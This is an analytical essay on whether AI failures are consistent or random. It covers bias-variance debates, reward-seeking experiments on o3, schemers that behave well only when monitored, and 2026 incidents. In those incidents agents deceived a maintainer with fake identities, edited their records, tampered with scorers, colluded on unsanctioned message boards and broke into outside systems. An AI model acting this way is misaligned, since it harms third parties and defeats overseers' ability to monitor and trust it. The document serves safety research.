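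There are reasons to doubt that interpretation. A more capable model may give more coherent answers because it understands the scenarios better, or because it has learned which opinions usually go together. The paper also raises the second possibility, that models are "merely parroting opinions". A model's questionnaire choices also may not predict how it acts as an agent with tools and a long task.

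A capable model could have preferences that are coherent on average and still give unpredictable answers to close questions. Suppose a model prefers A to B on 70% of runs, B to C on 70% and A to C on 85%. Its usual choices rank A first, B second and C third, but if it is asked twice to choose between A and B, its two answers will differ 42% of the time.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion with a measure that also accounts for correct answers and the probabilities models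 assign. An AI that checks another's work may therefore accept mistakes it would have made itself.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better models may favor certain wrong answers because those answers are closer to the truth. Their result also doesn't show whether either model would repeat its mistake. For example, two models could each choose the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half. They would agree whenever both were wrong, yet each would have a Brier error-incoherence of 0.5.

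The similarity may be weaker for agents. Fu and colleagues found that the two GPT-6 models ran out of time in a quarter to a third of their failures, compared with under a tenth for most other models. Several models from other companies more often changed settings that the task didn't permit them to touch. Mehta found that GPT-5 and Llama 4 were both wrong every time on about half of the tasks where at least one of them was, but on 16 tasks only one of the four models was wrong every time.

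Most of these findings can be true at once. Suppose an older model always fails 30 of 100 tasks and fails another 20 half the time, while a newer one always fails 5 and fails another 10 half the time. The failure rate falls from 40% to 10% and outcome consistency rises from 0.80 to 0.90, but error-incoherence doubles from 0.125 to 0.25. The newer model could also have steadier preferences and share more of its wrong answers with rival models, since some of its failures could still vary between runs.

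### Where the results still conflict

The studies are harder to reconcile on what happens as tasks become more difficult. Hägele and colleagues found that 2025 models made less consistent errors on tasks that took them longer, and they expect future AI's failures to be mostly inconsistent. But the added hazards in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* caused mainly consistent failures. On the office tasks, at least 77% of Opus 5's measured error and 85% of GPT-6 Astra's was bias.

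Neither result directly contradicts the trend with length. Hazards may make a task harder without making it longer, and a model whose errors are mostly consistent overall could still have less consistent errors on its longest tasks. To test this, researchers could group Li and colleagues' tasks by how many actions each model usually took, then calculate error-incoherence for each group. They would also need to compare the incorrect records from failed runs to distinguish a model that changes the wrong customer's booking on every attempt from one that makes a new mistake each time.

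## Theoretical arguments for and against incoherent failure

Measurements of existing models can't show how future, more capable ones will fail, so both sides of the debate also rely on theory. Hägele and colleagues offer two reasons to expect inconsistent failures, which they call motivating observations. They acknowledge that they did not investigate what makes errors less consistent.

### Optimizers and other dynamical systems

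A dynamical system is anything whose current state determines its next one, perhaps with some randomness. A language model writing text is one, since its state is the text so far and each new token changes it. For an agent, the state also includes the files or websites it is working on. Hägele and colleagues write that before reinforcement learning, a language model is a dynamical system but not an optimizer. Developers have to train it both to act as an optimizer and to do what people intend. They think it is unclear which of these properties will prove more robust.

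Anthropic's "Hot Mess" study argues that making a dynamical system act as an optimizer is often very hard, because the systems that optimize a fixed objective are "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. Measure generalizes length, area and volume. A line across a square contains infinitely many points but has zero area, so a random point in the square has essentially no chance of landing on the line.

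The following example is not in the paper. Take a system whose state is a single number x, which changes at every step according to two constants:

next x = m × x + c

If m is between −1 and 1, x settles at c/(1 − m). If the objective is to bring x to 0 from any starting point, c has to be exactly 0. The pairs (m, c) that achieve this lie on a line, so the optimizers have measure zero in the plane of all possible pairs.

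In practice, though, an approximate optimum is enough. If x only has to settle within 0.1 of 0, values of m and c drawn at random between −2 and 2 will work one time in 40. The chance shrinks quickly as the system grows. If the state consists of ten such numbers, each with its own random constants, the chance that all ten settle within 0.1 of 0 is about 1 in 10 quadrillion. This version of the argument seems sounder, and it fits the paper's claim that the difficulty increases as models gain broader capabilities and have more possible states and actions.

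RobertM called the argument vacuous and posted a rebuttal written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude argued that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic are also measure zero, so the same reasoning would predict that language models can't write coherent text. It added that developers use a training process designed to produce useful, goal-directed behavior rather than picking systems at random.

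Sohl-Dickstein agreed with the rebuttal and said it was his point. He argued that almost every interesting property is equally rare, so developers have to work hard to get any of them, including acting as an optimizer. RobertM also objected to the paper's weaker claim that acting as an optimizer should not be easier to train than other properties, and linked to an article that he thought gave reasons to doubt it. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the article did not address which property comes first. As a model's training loss approaches zero, he wrote, the model becomes both a perfect optimizer and perfectly aligned with its training goal. The open question is what goes wrong in models that are very good but still imperfect.

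If every useful property is equally rare, we can't use rarity to predict which one a model will acquire first. The rarity argument may even count against the paper's position. Systems that optimize the intended objective are measure zero among optimizers, so someone who trusted this reasoning could conclude that any optimizer will almost certainly have the wrong objective. The argument does give a reason not to assume that a capable AI will be an optimizer by default, but that is a much weaker claim than the forecast that its failures will be inconsistent.

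Sohl-Dickstein's remark about zero loss also holds only for situations that training covers. The game-playing agent that learned to run to the right could have had a perfect training record without pursuing the coin. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) write that reinforcement learning agents often show unintended goal-directed behavior outside their training conditions, and that researchers have no principled way to predict this behavior from their training history. They studied more than 100 ways of training agents on one or more tasks in sequence and tested the agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

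### Errors that build up over a run

The "Hot Mess" study also expects incoherent failure because variance usually accumulates over a run unless something corrects it. If each step adds an independent random error with variance σ² and nothing corrects these errors, the variance after T steps is Tσ², so the endpoints of long runs vary more than those of short ones.

But error-incoherence is variance's share of the error, not its amount. If every step also misses by a fixed amount δ in the same direction, these misses add up to Tδ, and the bias² is T²δ². Then:

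error-incoherence = Tσ² / (Tσ² + T²δ²) = σ² / (σ² + Tδ²)

In this model, the ratio falls as runs get longer because a steady drift grows faster than random scatter. The table below uses σ² = 1 and δ = 0.1. In the version with correction, each step first removes a tenth of the deviation built up so far.

| Steps | Bias², uncorrected | Variance, uncorrected | Error-incoherence, uncorrected | Bias², corrected | Variance, corrected | Error-incoherence, corrected |
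|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 4.6 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 1 | 5.3 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 1 | 5.3 | 0.84 |

Correction makes errors far smaller on long runs, but variance then makes up a larger share of the error. So accumulating variance does not by itself explain why error-incoherence rose with length in the study. Error-incoherence rises only if bias grows more slowly than variance. That could happen if a model misunderstands part of a task at the start, which adds a fixed amount of bias, and then makes only random slips.

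### Three failures that the measure combines

A LessWrong user accepted the finding about long runs but argued that the study treated several problems as one. The user described three ways an agent can cause harm and proposed a test for each.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track | The agent reads a crucial instruction or warning early on, but after thousands of tokens it no longer affects what the agent does | Repeat the information just before the decision |
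| Not checking | The agent could have discovered the danger by asking a question or using a tool, but did not look | Offer the agent a way to ask for more information before it acts |
| Wrong priorities | The agent takes all the relevant information into account and does the harmful thing anyway | See which failures remain after both of the other tests |

The user predicted that losing track causes most of the inconsistency in the study, because it should become more common as runs get longer, while the other two causes should stay about as common however long the run is. The user based this on their own long coding sessions, in which they often saw Claude lose sight of a feature's original description after many smaller requirements had piled up.

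The distinction is useful for fixing agents, but it doesn't divide variance as neatly as the user suggested. An agent that never checks whether a database is in use before deleting it will fail the same way on every run, which would count as bias in the study. If the agent checks on half its runs, much of the same failure counts as variance. Each of the three problems can therefore contribute to both bias and variance.

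The prediction also fits some of the study's tests better than others. GPQA and MMLU questions are short, and the models had no tools for looking anything up, so their errors can't come from failing to check something. A model could still lose track of a question during thousands of tokens of its own reasoning, but it would have far less to remember than an agent in a coding session.

The first proposed test also has a weakness. Repeating a warning just before a decision refreshes the agent's memory, but it also signals that the warning matters here, which might change the behavior of an agent with the wrong priorities. Researchers could check for this by repeating the warning in very short runs, where the agent can't have lost track of it. If the reminder helps just as much in those runs, forgetting is probably not the explanation.

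The "Hot Mess" study emphasizes reward hacking, but the user drew a different practical lesson from it: training should include more situations where safety information is far back in the text or the agent has to find it. Environments like SWE-bench provide good context and allow retries, and a single careless action in them is rarely catastrophic. The user considered incoherence a more pressing danger than scheming because companies are already giving unreliable agents access to important systems.

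### If capabilities generalize further than alignment

RobertM asked why anyone should feel reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. David Johnston's answer gives the clearest account of how error-incoherence could be relevant to the classic fear of a misaligned superintelligence whose capabilities generalize further than its alignment. Johnston argued that such an AI would know the best way to pursue its wrong objective and would act randomly only where randomness was at least as good as any fixed plan, so its failures should be mostly consistent.

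If alignment generalizes as well as capabilities do, an advanced AI in a new situation would make mistakes more often than it would competently pursue a wrong goal. Johnston saw no reason for these mistakes to resemble one another. They could be random or depend heavily on unimportant details. A very capable model with high variance and low bias would therefore be evidence against the classic fear that advanced AI will competently pursue a wrong goal.

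Johnston also considered an AI that picks an objective at random and then pursues it competently, which would make it both high-variance and dangerous. He thought such an AI would be unstable, because to keep changing its objective it would have to lose a lot of information about its earlier ones, and a system that keeps forgetting its aims will flail instead of achieving anything.

This seems less convincing for language models as companies use them. Separate runs usually share no memory, so each could start with a different aim. Within a run, though, the text gives the model a record of what it has done. An agent could therefore pursue one harmful goal competently for a whole run and another in the next. The study would count much of this as variance because it compares runs. Sohl-Dickstein expected the aims of an error-incoherent model to change over time as well as between runs, but the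 study did not test whether aims change within a run.

Johnston was confident about the direction of the evidence but not its strength. He thought a well-calibrated summary would present the paper as only very slight evidence that the failures of far more capable AI will come from confusion more often than from scheming. He and RobertM also disagreed about what follows if the evidence is good. RobertM asked whether he should lower his estimate of the chance of a misaligned superintelligence that isn't a schemer, which he had never thought very likely. Johnston replied that RobertM should consider misaligned superintelligence of any kind less likely, unless he could show that the evidence was irrelevant.

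### Whether a schemer would show up

RobertM thought the "Hot Mess" study was irrelevant to the case that worried him most, a scheming AI that behaves well while people are observing it so that it can pursue a different goal later. He argued that such an AI could look harmless and "incoherent" during measurement, regardless of whether bias or variance shrinks faster as models improve. He had also complained that the paper basically excluded such systems by assumption.

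Sohl-Dickstein disagreed. A schemer consistently brings about a specific outcome that its developers don't want, he wrote, so its failures map cleanly onto bias.

An invented example can test both claims. An agent processes payments and makes a random mistake on 2% of runs. When it can tell that nobody is monitoring a task, it always diverts the money. Researchers give it 1,000 different tasks, run each many times, and score every run as a pass or a failure.

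| Unmonitored tasks out of 1,000 | Average failure rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.93 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 11.8% | 0.15 |

With 100 unmonitored tasks, most of the error is bias, as Sohl-Dickstein expected. With no unmonitored tasks, the agent gets the same score as an honest agent that makes the same slips, so RobertM is right that a test can miss the scheming completely. Sohl-Dickstein's reply describes the agent's failures once they happen, while RobertM's objection is about what researchers can learn beforehand.

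Even if the agent misbehaves during the test, its misbehavior may not count as bias. Suppose monitoring fails at random on 5% of the runs of every task. Leaving aside its random slips, the agent diverts the money on those runs and processes the payment correctly on the others. Its failure rate is 5% and its error-incoherence is 0.95, although it follows the same rule every time. A schemer that sabotaged one run in 20 at random to make detection harder would get the same score.

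This is a more serious problem for Sohl-Dickstein's reply, because here the schemer's failures don't count as bias at all. The measure records how often the outcome changes between runs of a task, and a fixed goal can produce different outcomes when opportunities differ. If the researchers knew what triggered the misbehavior, they could analyze the unmonitored runs separately and would find an error-incoherence of 0. But a schemer is dangerous largely because its developers don't know what triggers its misbehavior.

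How much a high ratio should reassure anyone therefore depends on how likely the test is to reveal a wrong goal. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that capabilities generalize further than alignment, and an 80% chance of a high ratio if they don't. If the chance of a high ratio when they do is only 20%, observing one should lower the reader's 30% estimate to about 10%. But if wrong goals usually stay hidden in tests, so that this chance is 60%, the estimate should fall only to 24%. Johnston's argument holds in this weaker form. If a schemer and an honest model would always score the same on a test, the result would be no evidence of which one was tested.

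### Two kinds of bias

Hägele and colleagues connect their results to reward hacking and goal misspecification by splitting bias into two parts:

BIAS = BIAS_MESA + BIAS_SPEC

BIAS_MESA, named after the term "mesa-optimizer", is the gap between the model's average behavior and its training objective. BIAS_SPEC is the gap between that training objective and the objective the developers intended.

The study's measure of error uses the square of the bias, and squaring a sum produces a cross term:

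BIAS² = BIAS_MESA² + BIAS_SPEC² + 2 × BIAS_MESA × BIAS_SPEC

The two gaps can therefore partly cancel out. Suppose a company wants an AI to write 500-word reports, but training mistakenly rewards reports for being as close as possible to 800 words. A weak model averages 700 words because it hasn't fully learned what the training rewards. Its BIAS_MESA is −100 and its BIAS_SPEC is +300. The table adds a stronger model that has learned the training objective perfectly and varies less between runs.

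| Model | Average length | BIAS_MESA | BIAS_SPEC | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 700 | −100 | 300 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.20 |
| Stronger | 800 | 0 | 300 | 90,000 | 400 | 90,400 | 0.004 |

The stronger model is better at what it was trained to do and more predictable, but its reports are further from what the company wanted. The weaker model's failure to learn the objective had hidden part of the company's mistake.

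This situation concerns Hägele and colleagues, who expect variance and BIAS_MESA to approach zero as models become more capable. BIAS_SPEC would then make up most of the error wherever developers had trained for the wrong objective. They assume a sound training objective when they forecast inconsistent failures, so they also stress reward hacking and goal misspecification.

The weak point is the assumption that BIAS_MESA will approach zero. Training can push BIAS_MESA towards zero in the situations it covers, but the bias may remain large elsewhere. The agent that ran past the coin had a sound training objective, so its BIAS_SPEC was zero. Its BIAS_MESA was close to zero while the coin stayed at the right-hand end of the level, but became large when someone moved the coin. People who think capabilities generalize further than alignment expect this kind of gap to persist in very capable models,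 so the authors' assumption comes close to assuming that these people are wrong.

### Which tendencies training strengthens

Experiments on reinforcement learning offer some evidence about this gap. During training, an automated grader, such as a set of unit tests or another AI model, scores the model's outputs. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, observing the model's behavior isn't enough to tell which it has learned.

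Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior. To measure this, they train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy reads that the grader prefers option X while users or the company's leaders prefer Y, and the other reads the reverse. The documents never show an AI acting on these preferences, because the model might then imitate that AI.

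The researchers then give both copies the same tasks. Write p for the share of runs on which the model chooses X after reading that the grader prefers it, and q for the share after reading that the grader prefers Y:

gap = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers could have stated the preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might recognize that as a test and choose whatever it thought the evaluators wanted. GPT-5.5 did this in one of their examples.

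They gave the grader and someone else opposing preferences because a simpler version of the method had failed. In that version, they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law preferred a particular coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. With opposing preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three such models had been trained to please on a set of short programming tasks.

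Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. They first tested matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose during training. The gap changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities.

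They also tested whether the model would keep an explicit promise to be honest when it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The last column below, which is not from their paper, treats the results as repeated runs of one pass-or-fail task on which keeping the promise is correct.

| Version of o3 | What it read about the grader | Promises broken | Error-incoherence (calculated) |
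|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Rewards completing the task | 40% | 0.60 |
| Early | Rewards honesty | 24% | 0.76 |
| Late | Rewards completing the task | 87% | 0.13 |
| Late | Rewards honesty | 9% | 0.91 |

By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one. The two copies of the late version differed only in the documents they had read, yet one would look like a hot mess that rarely fails and the other like a consistently dishonest model. Someone who measured only the copy that expected the grader to reward honesty would learn little about how the other behaves. This is the same problem as in the payment agent example, now in a real model, although it doesn't show that o3 was hiding a long-term plan.

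The experiment is also evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's errors more consistent, at least when the model believes that the grader and its developers want different things. Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Training it to cheat on tests for reward increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Breaking a promise because the grader rewards it would count as BIAS_SPEC if the grader's score is the training objective. These results therefore support the concern about reward hacking in the "Hot Mess" study more than its forecast of inconsistent failure.

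A reward-seeker's behavior is harder to predict when no grader is present. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval it was pursuing is then undefined, so nothing ties its behavior to what its developers intend. It might fail inconsistently. But some models might seek reward only to protect another goal, for example by avoiding changes to themselves. These models would be scheming, and would have no reason to keep seeking graders' approval once it no longer served that goal. The method can't distinguish them from models that seek reward for its own sake.

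The honesty test also calls for caution. After reading that the grader rewarded completion, the late version broke its promise about as often as it had before reading anything, so the large gap between the two copies came mainly from the one that read the opposite. Both copies of the early version became more honest, and the researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. They also stress that their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested, because a model may seek reward in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

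In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, since the models and their training differ in many ways.

### Why a general strategy might win

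*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. As a simplified example, suppose a training run can reinforce successful behavior 1,000 times. With only one environment, it can reinforce a habit that works there just as often as a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. With 100 environments, it can reinforce each specialized habit only about ten times, but it can still reinforce the general strategy in all of them.

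The general strategy may be very rare at the start of training, but in the toy model, greater diversity can make up for this disadvantage. On a log-log plot, the boundary between runs where reward-seeking wins and runs where it loses is roughly a straight line, so the diversity needed grows roughly as a power of the strategy's initial rarity.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It is partly meant to give researchers common ground for testing the mostly qualitative arguments made so far about how traits spread.

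If more diverse training does favor reward-seeking, the broad training that makes models generally capable could also make them fail in a shared way. The study's tests might not reveal this. On GPQA, a model that seeks only a high score and one that aims to answer correctly will both try to give the correct answer, so reward-seeking would add no bias.

A trait can also spread without contributing to the reward at all. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it says:

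change in a trait's average = covariance between the trait and reproductive success

In reinforcement learning, "reproductive success" is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of an output, scaled so that the average factor is 1. Suppose half of a model's outputs have some trait. If training multiplies the probability of those outputs by 1.1 on average and the probability of the rest by 0.9, the covariance between the trait and reproductive success is 0.05, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 55%. The share rises by the same amount whether the trait caused the higher reward or merely tended to accompany it.

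In the paper's first experiment, the reward depended only on a hidden measure of each action's quality. The researchers gave some actions an irrelevant trait and varied its correlation with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched these changes. If no action had the trait at the start, it never appeared.

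Sohl-Dickstein claims that AI companies put no meaningful pressure on how errors divide into bias and variance. He may be right that nobody trains for the division directly, but training could still change it if it is correlated with something training rewards. Training might raise the share of bias by reinforcing a consistent bad habit that tends to accompany good work, or raise the share of variance by reinforcing a similarly correlated tendency to try a different approach on every run.

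Training against misbehavior may have the opposite problem and generalize too little. Højmark and colleagues warn that it might change only a reward-seeking model's beliefs about what graders reward in particular settings, not its underlying preferences. They cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), whose alignment training carried over much less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. This gives some support to the view that capabilities generalize further than alignment, but it doesn't show that the model competently pursues some other goal in those situations, as in the classic fear.

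Error-incoherence would not settle that either, because it measures only the variation between runs of the same task. Suppose a model behaves well in one context, flatters users in a second and deletes files without asking in a third, and does so on every run. All of its error would count as bias, even if no single goal explains both the flattery and the deletions.

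## Misbehaviour by AI agents in 2026

Hägele and colleagues forecast that the failures of future AI would look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal the AI was not trained to pursue. In 2026, agents running on much newer models than the ones they studied attacked real people and organisations during tests. None of the investigations into these attacks was designed to measure error-incoherence, but they show how often the behaviour recurred and what the agents seemed to be trying to do.

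### A cybersecurity test in Britain

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with agents based on seven models. The agents had to solve a challenge in a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do.

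AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, lists 19 actions against real people and organisations from 10 of the runs. One of these runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 35 attempts in all. The other nine used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form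 of dishonesty".

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to solve the exercise. It had no instructions to deceive people or to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the internet access and the missing filters.

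### Nine runs out of 43

The following calculation is not in any of the investigations. It treats the 43 Mythos 5 runs as repeated attempts at one pass-or-fail task, and counts a run as correct if it contained no unsanctioned action:

error = 9/43 = 0.209

bias² = (9/43)² = 0.044

variance = (9/43) × (34/43) = 0.165

error-incoherence = 0.165/0.209 = 0.79

Variance makes up 0.79 of the error, so by the study's measure the failures are mostly inconsistent. This ratio means only that a second run would probably have gone differently. It does not measure whether the steps within a run served a single aim. In the worst run they plainly did, as the agent with the invented identities kept to one plan and adapted when it met resistance.

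For GPT-5.6 Sol, which misbehaved in one run in 35, the ratio is 0.97. It is higher because the misbehaviour was rarer, not more confused.

The figure of 0.79 is also rough. AISI used two simulated networks, and some of the prompts were faulty, so the 43 runs were not all attempts at the same task. If all nine bad runs had come from 20 runs with one set-up, and the other 23 had gone well, the ratio for that set-up would be 0.55. The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

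### Replays of the worst run

AISI researchers then tested how firmly Mythos 5 had been committed to its plan. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the model continue from a summary of its work up to just before it submitted the malicious code. Another program simulated the responses from the internet, so the replays could not affect anyone. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

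Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. The ratios below are again calculated from the published counts.

| Where the runs began | Runs with an attack or other unsanctioned action | Error-incoherence (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the exercise | 9 of 43 | 0.79 |
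| Just before the code submission, with 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 | 0 |
| The same point, with an added instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 | 0.88 |

The same conduct can therefore look mostly inconsistent or completely consistent, depending on where the runs begin. At the start of the exercise, it was uncertain whether an agent would come up with a plan like this, but once one had, it kept going. However, the replays all continue a single run, and Mythos 5 might have been easier to deflect in the other eight runs.

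The researchers also asked the model directly about the attack. When given about four or more clarifications, it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, yet it attacked just as often. Several other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, although its size depended on how the researchers worded the question.

Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real and identified 15 kinds of bad argument in their answers. In 90% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was fake, although many human programmers keep such files. All 15 kinds supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless reasoning would presumably have produced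 some mistakes in the other direction, so this looks like a consistent error in the statistical sense. The researchers call it "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they say this is hard to establish.

To see whether the incident was a fluke, they also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. Because Mythos 5's average rate was 60%, its error-incoherence can't exceed 0.4, however the attacks were spread over the scenarios. Its misbehaviour was therefore mostly consistent in this test, unlike in the original 43 runs. Astra's result is harder to interpret because it correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

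When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack in these scenarios, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. Opus 5 and several other models mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. So some of the variation between Mythos 5's runs may have come from differences in opportunity, as with the invented payment agent that diverted money only when nobody was watching.

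### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a separate set of failures in seven runs by four models. An outside partner had built the exercises used in all seven runs. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | Runs | What happened | How the model treated signs that its targets were real |
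|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | It mostly described the internet as simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
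| An internal research model | 1 | It broke into neighbouring systems after its own target shut down | It decided that the internet was a replica, but stopped when it recognised a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this run in depth |

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, so attacks like these were very rare overall, but they may have been common on particular tasks. Four separate runs of the Opus 4.7 exercise attacked the same company, which suggests a consistent misreading of that exercise. How consistent it was depends on how many other runs did not attack the company.

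In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgment, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

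In an experiment that illustrates the bias, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion after only 1% of its actions.

Another experiment resembles the reminder test that a LessWrong user proposed for agents that lose track of their instructions. The researchers replayed the run from points near harmful actions and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs what it was told.

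The internal research model's decision to stop, which seems more responsible than the behaviour in the other incidents, was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have about an even chance of continuing for 120 actions. If the chances were not independent, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

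When the researchers added an instruction that this model could end a broken exercise without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. This is evidence that attacking outsiders was not a goal in itself for the model.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If the exercise is treated as a single pass-or-fail task, these rates give an error-incoherence of 0.2 for Mythos 5 and 0.7 for the newer models. In this case, the models with higher error-incoherence behaved better.

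Anthropic suspects that changes to its training explain some of the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues saw a similar improvement in their scenarios but are less sure, because the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident involved agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In July 2026, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

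*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by Greenblatt and two METR staff members. One agent set up the board after concluding that its exercise was impossible to solve legitimately. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours, and they soon found a general way to obtain answers without doing the exercises. But they mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had clearly cheated.

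Over the following days, the agents spent much of their effort making the cheating look legitimate. They tried to tamper with the scorer and with records of their own actions. Some deliberately ended their runs, risking their own results, so that the others could learn how the scoring worked.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. In their private reasoning, agents most often wrote that they were joining to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular exercises, or credentials and computing resources to share. Despite the attempts to falsify records, the investigators found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

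Treating the 1,200 agents as independent runs of one task would give an attack rate of 58% and an error-incoherence of 0.42. That figure would mean very little, because hundreds of the agents were using a method that one of them had worked out and shared. It is unclear how many would have attacked Hugging Face if they had really been isolated. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind most of the activity, so the investigators could not replay the incident as AISI and Anthropic did with their own incidents. Nearly all the investigators' data came from a single week, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

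### Agents that copy one another

Controlled experiments can show how much agents influence each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy the faulty test, but 7% of agents did so when working alone.

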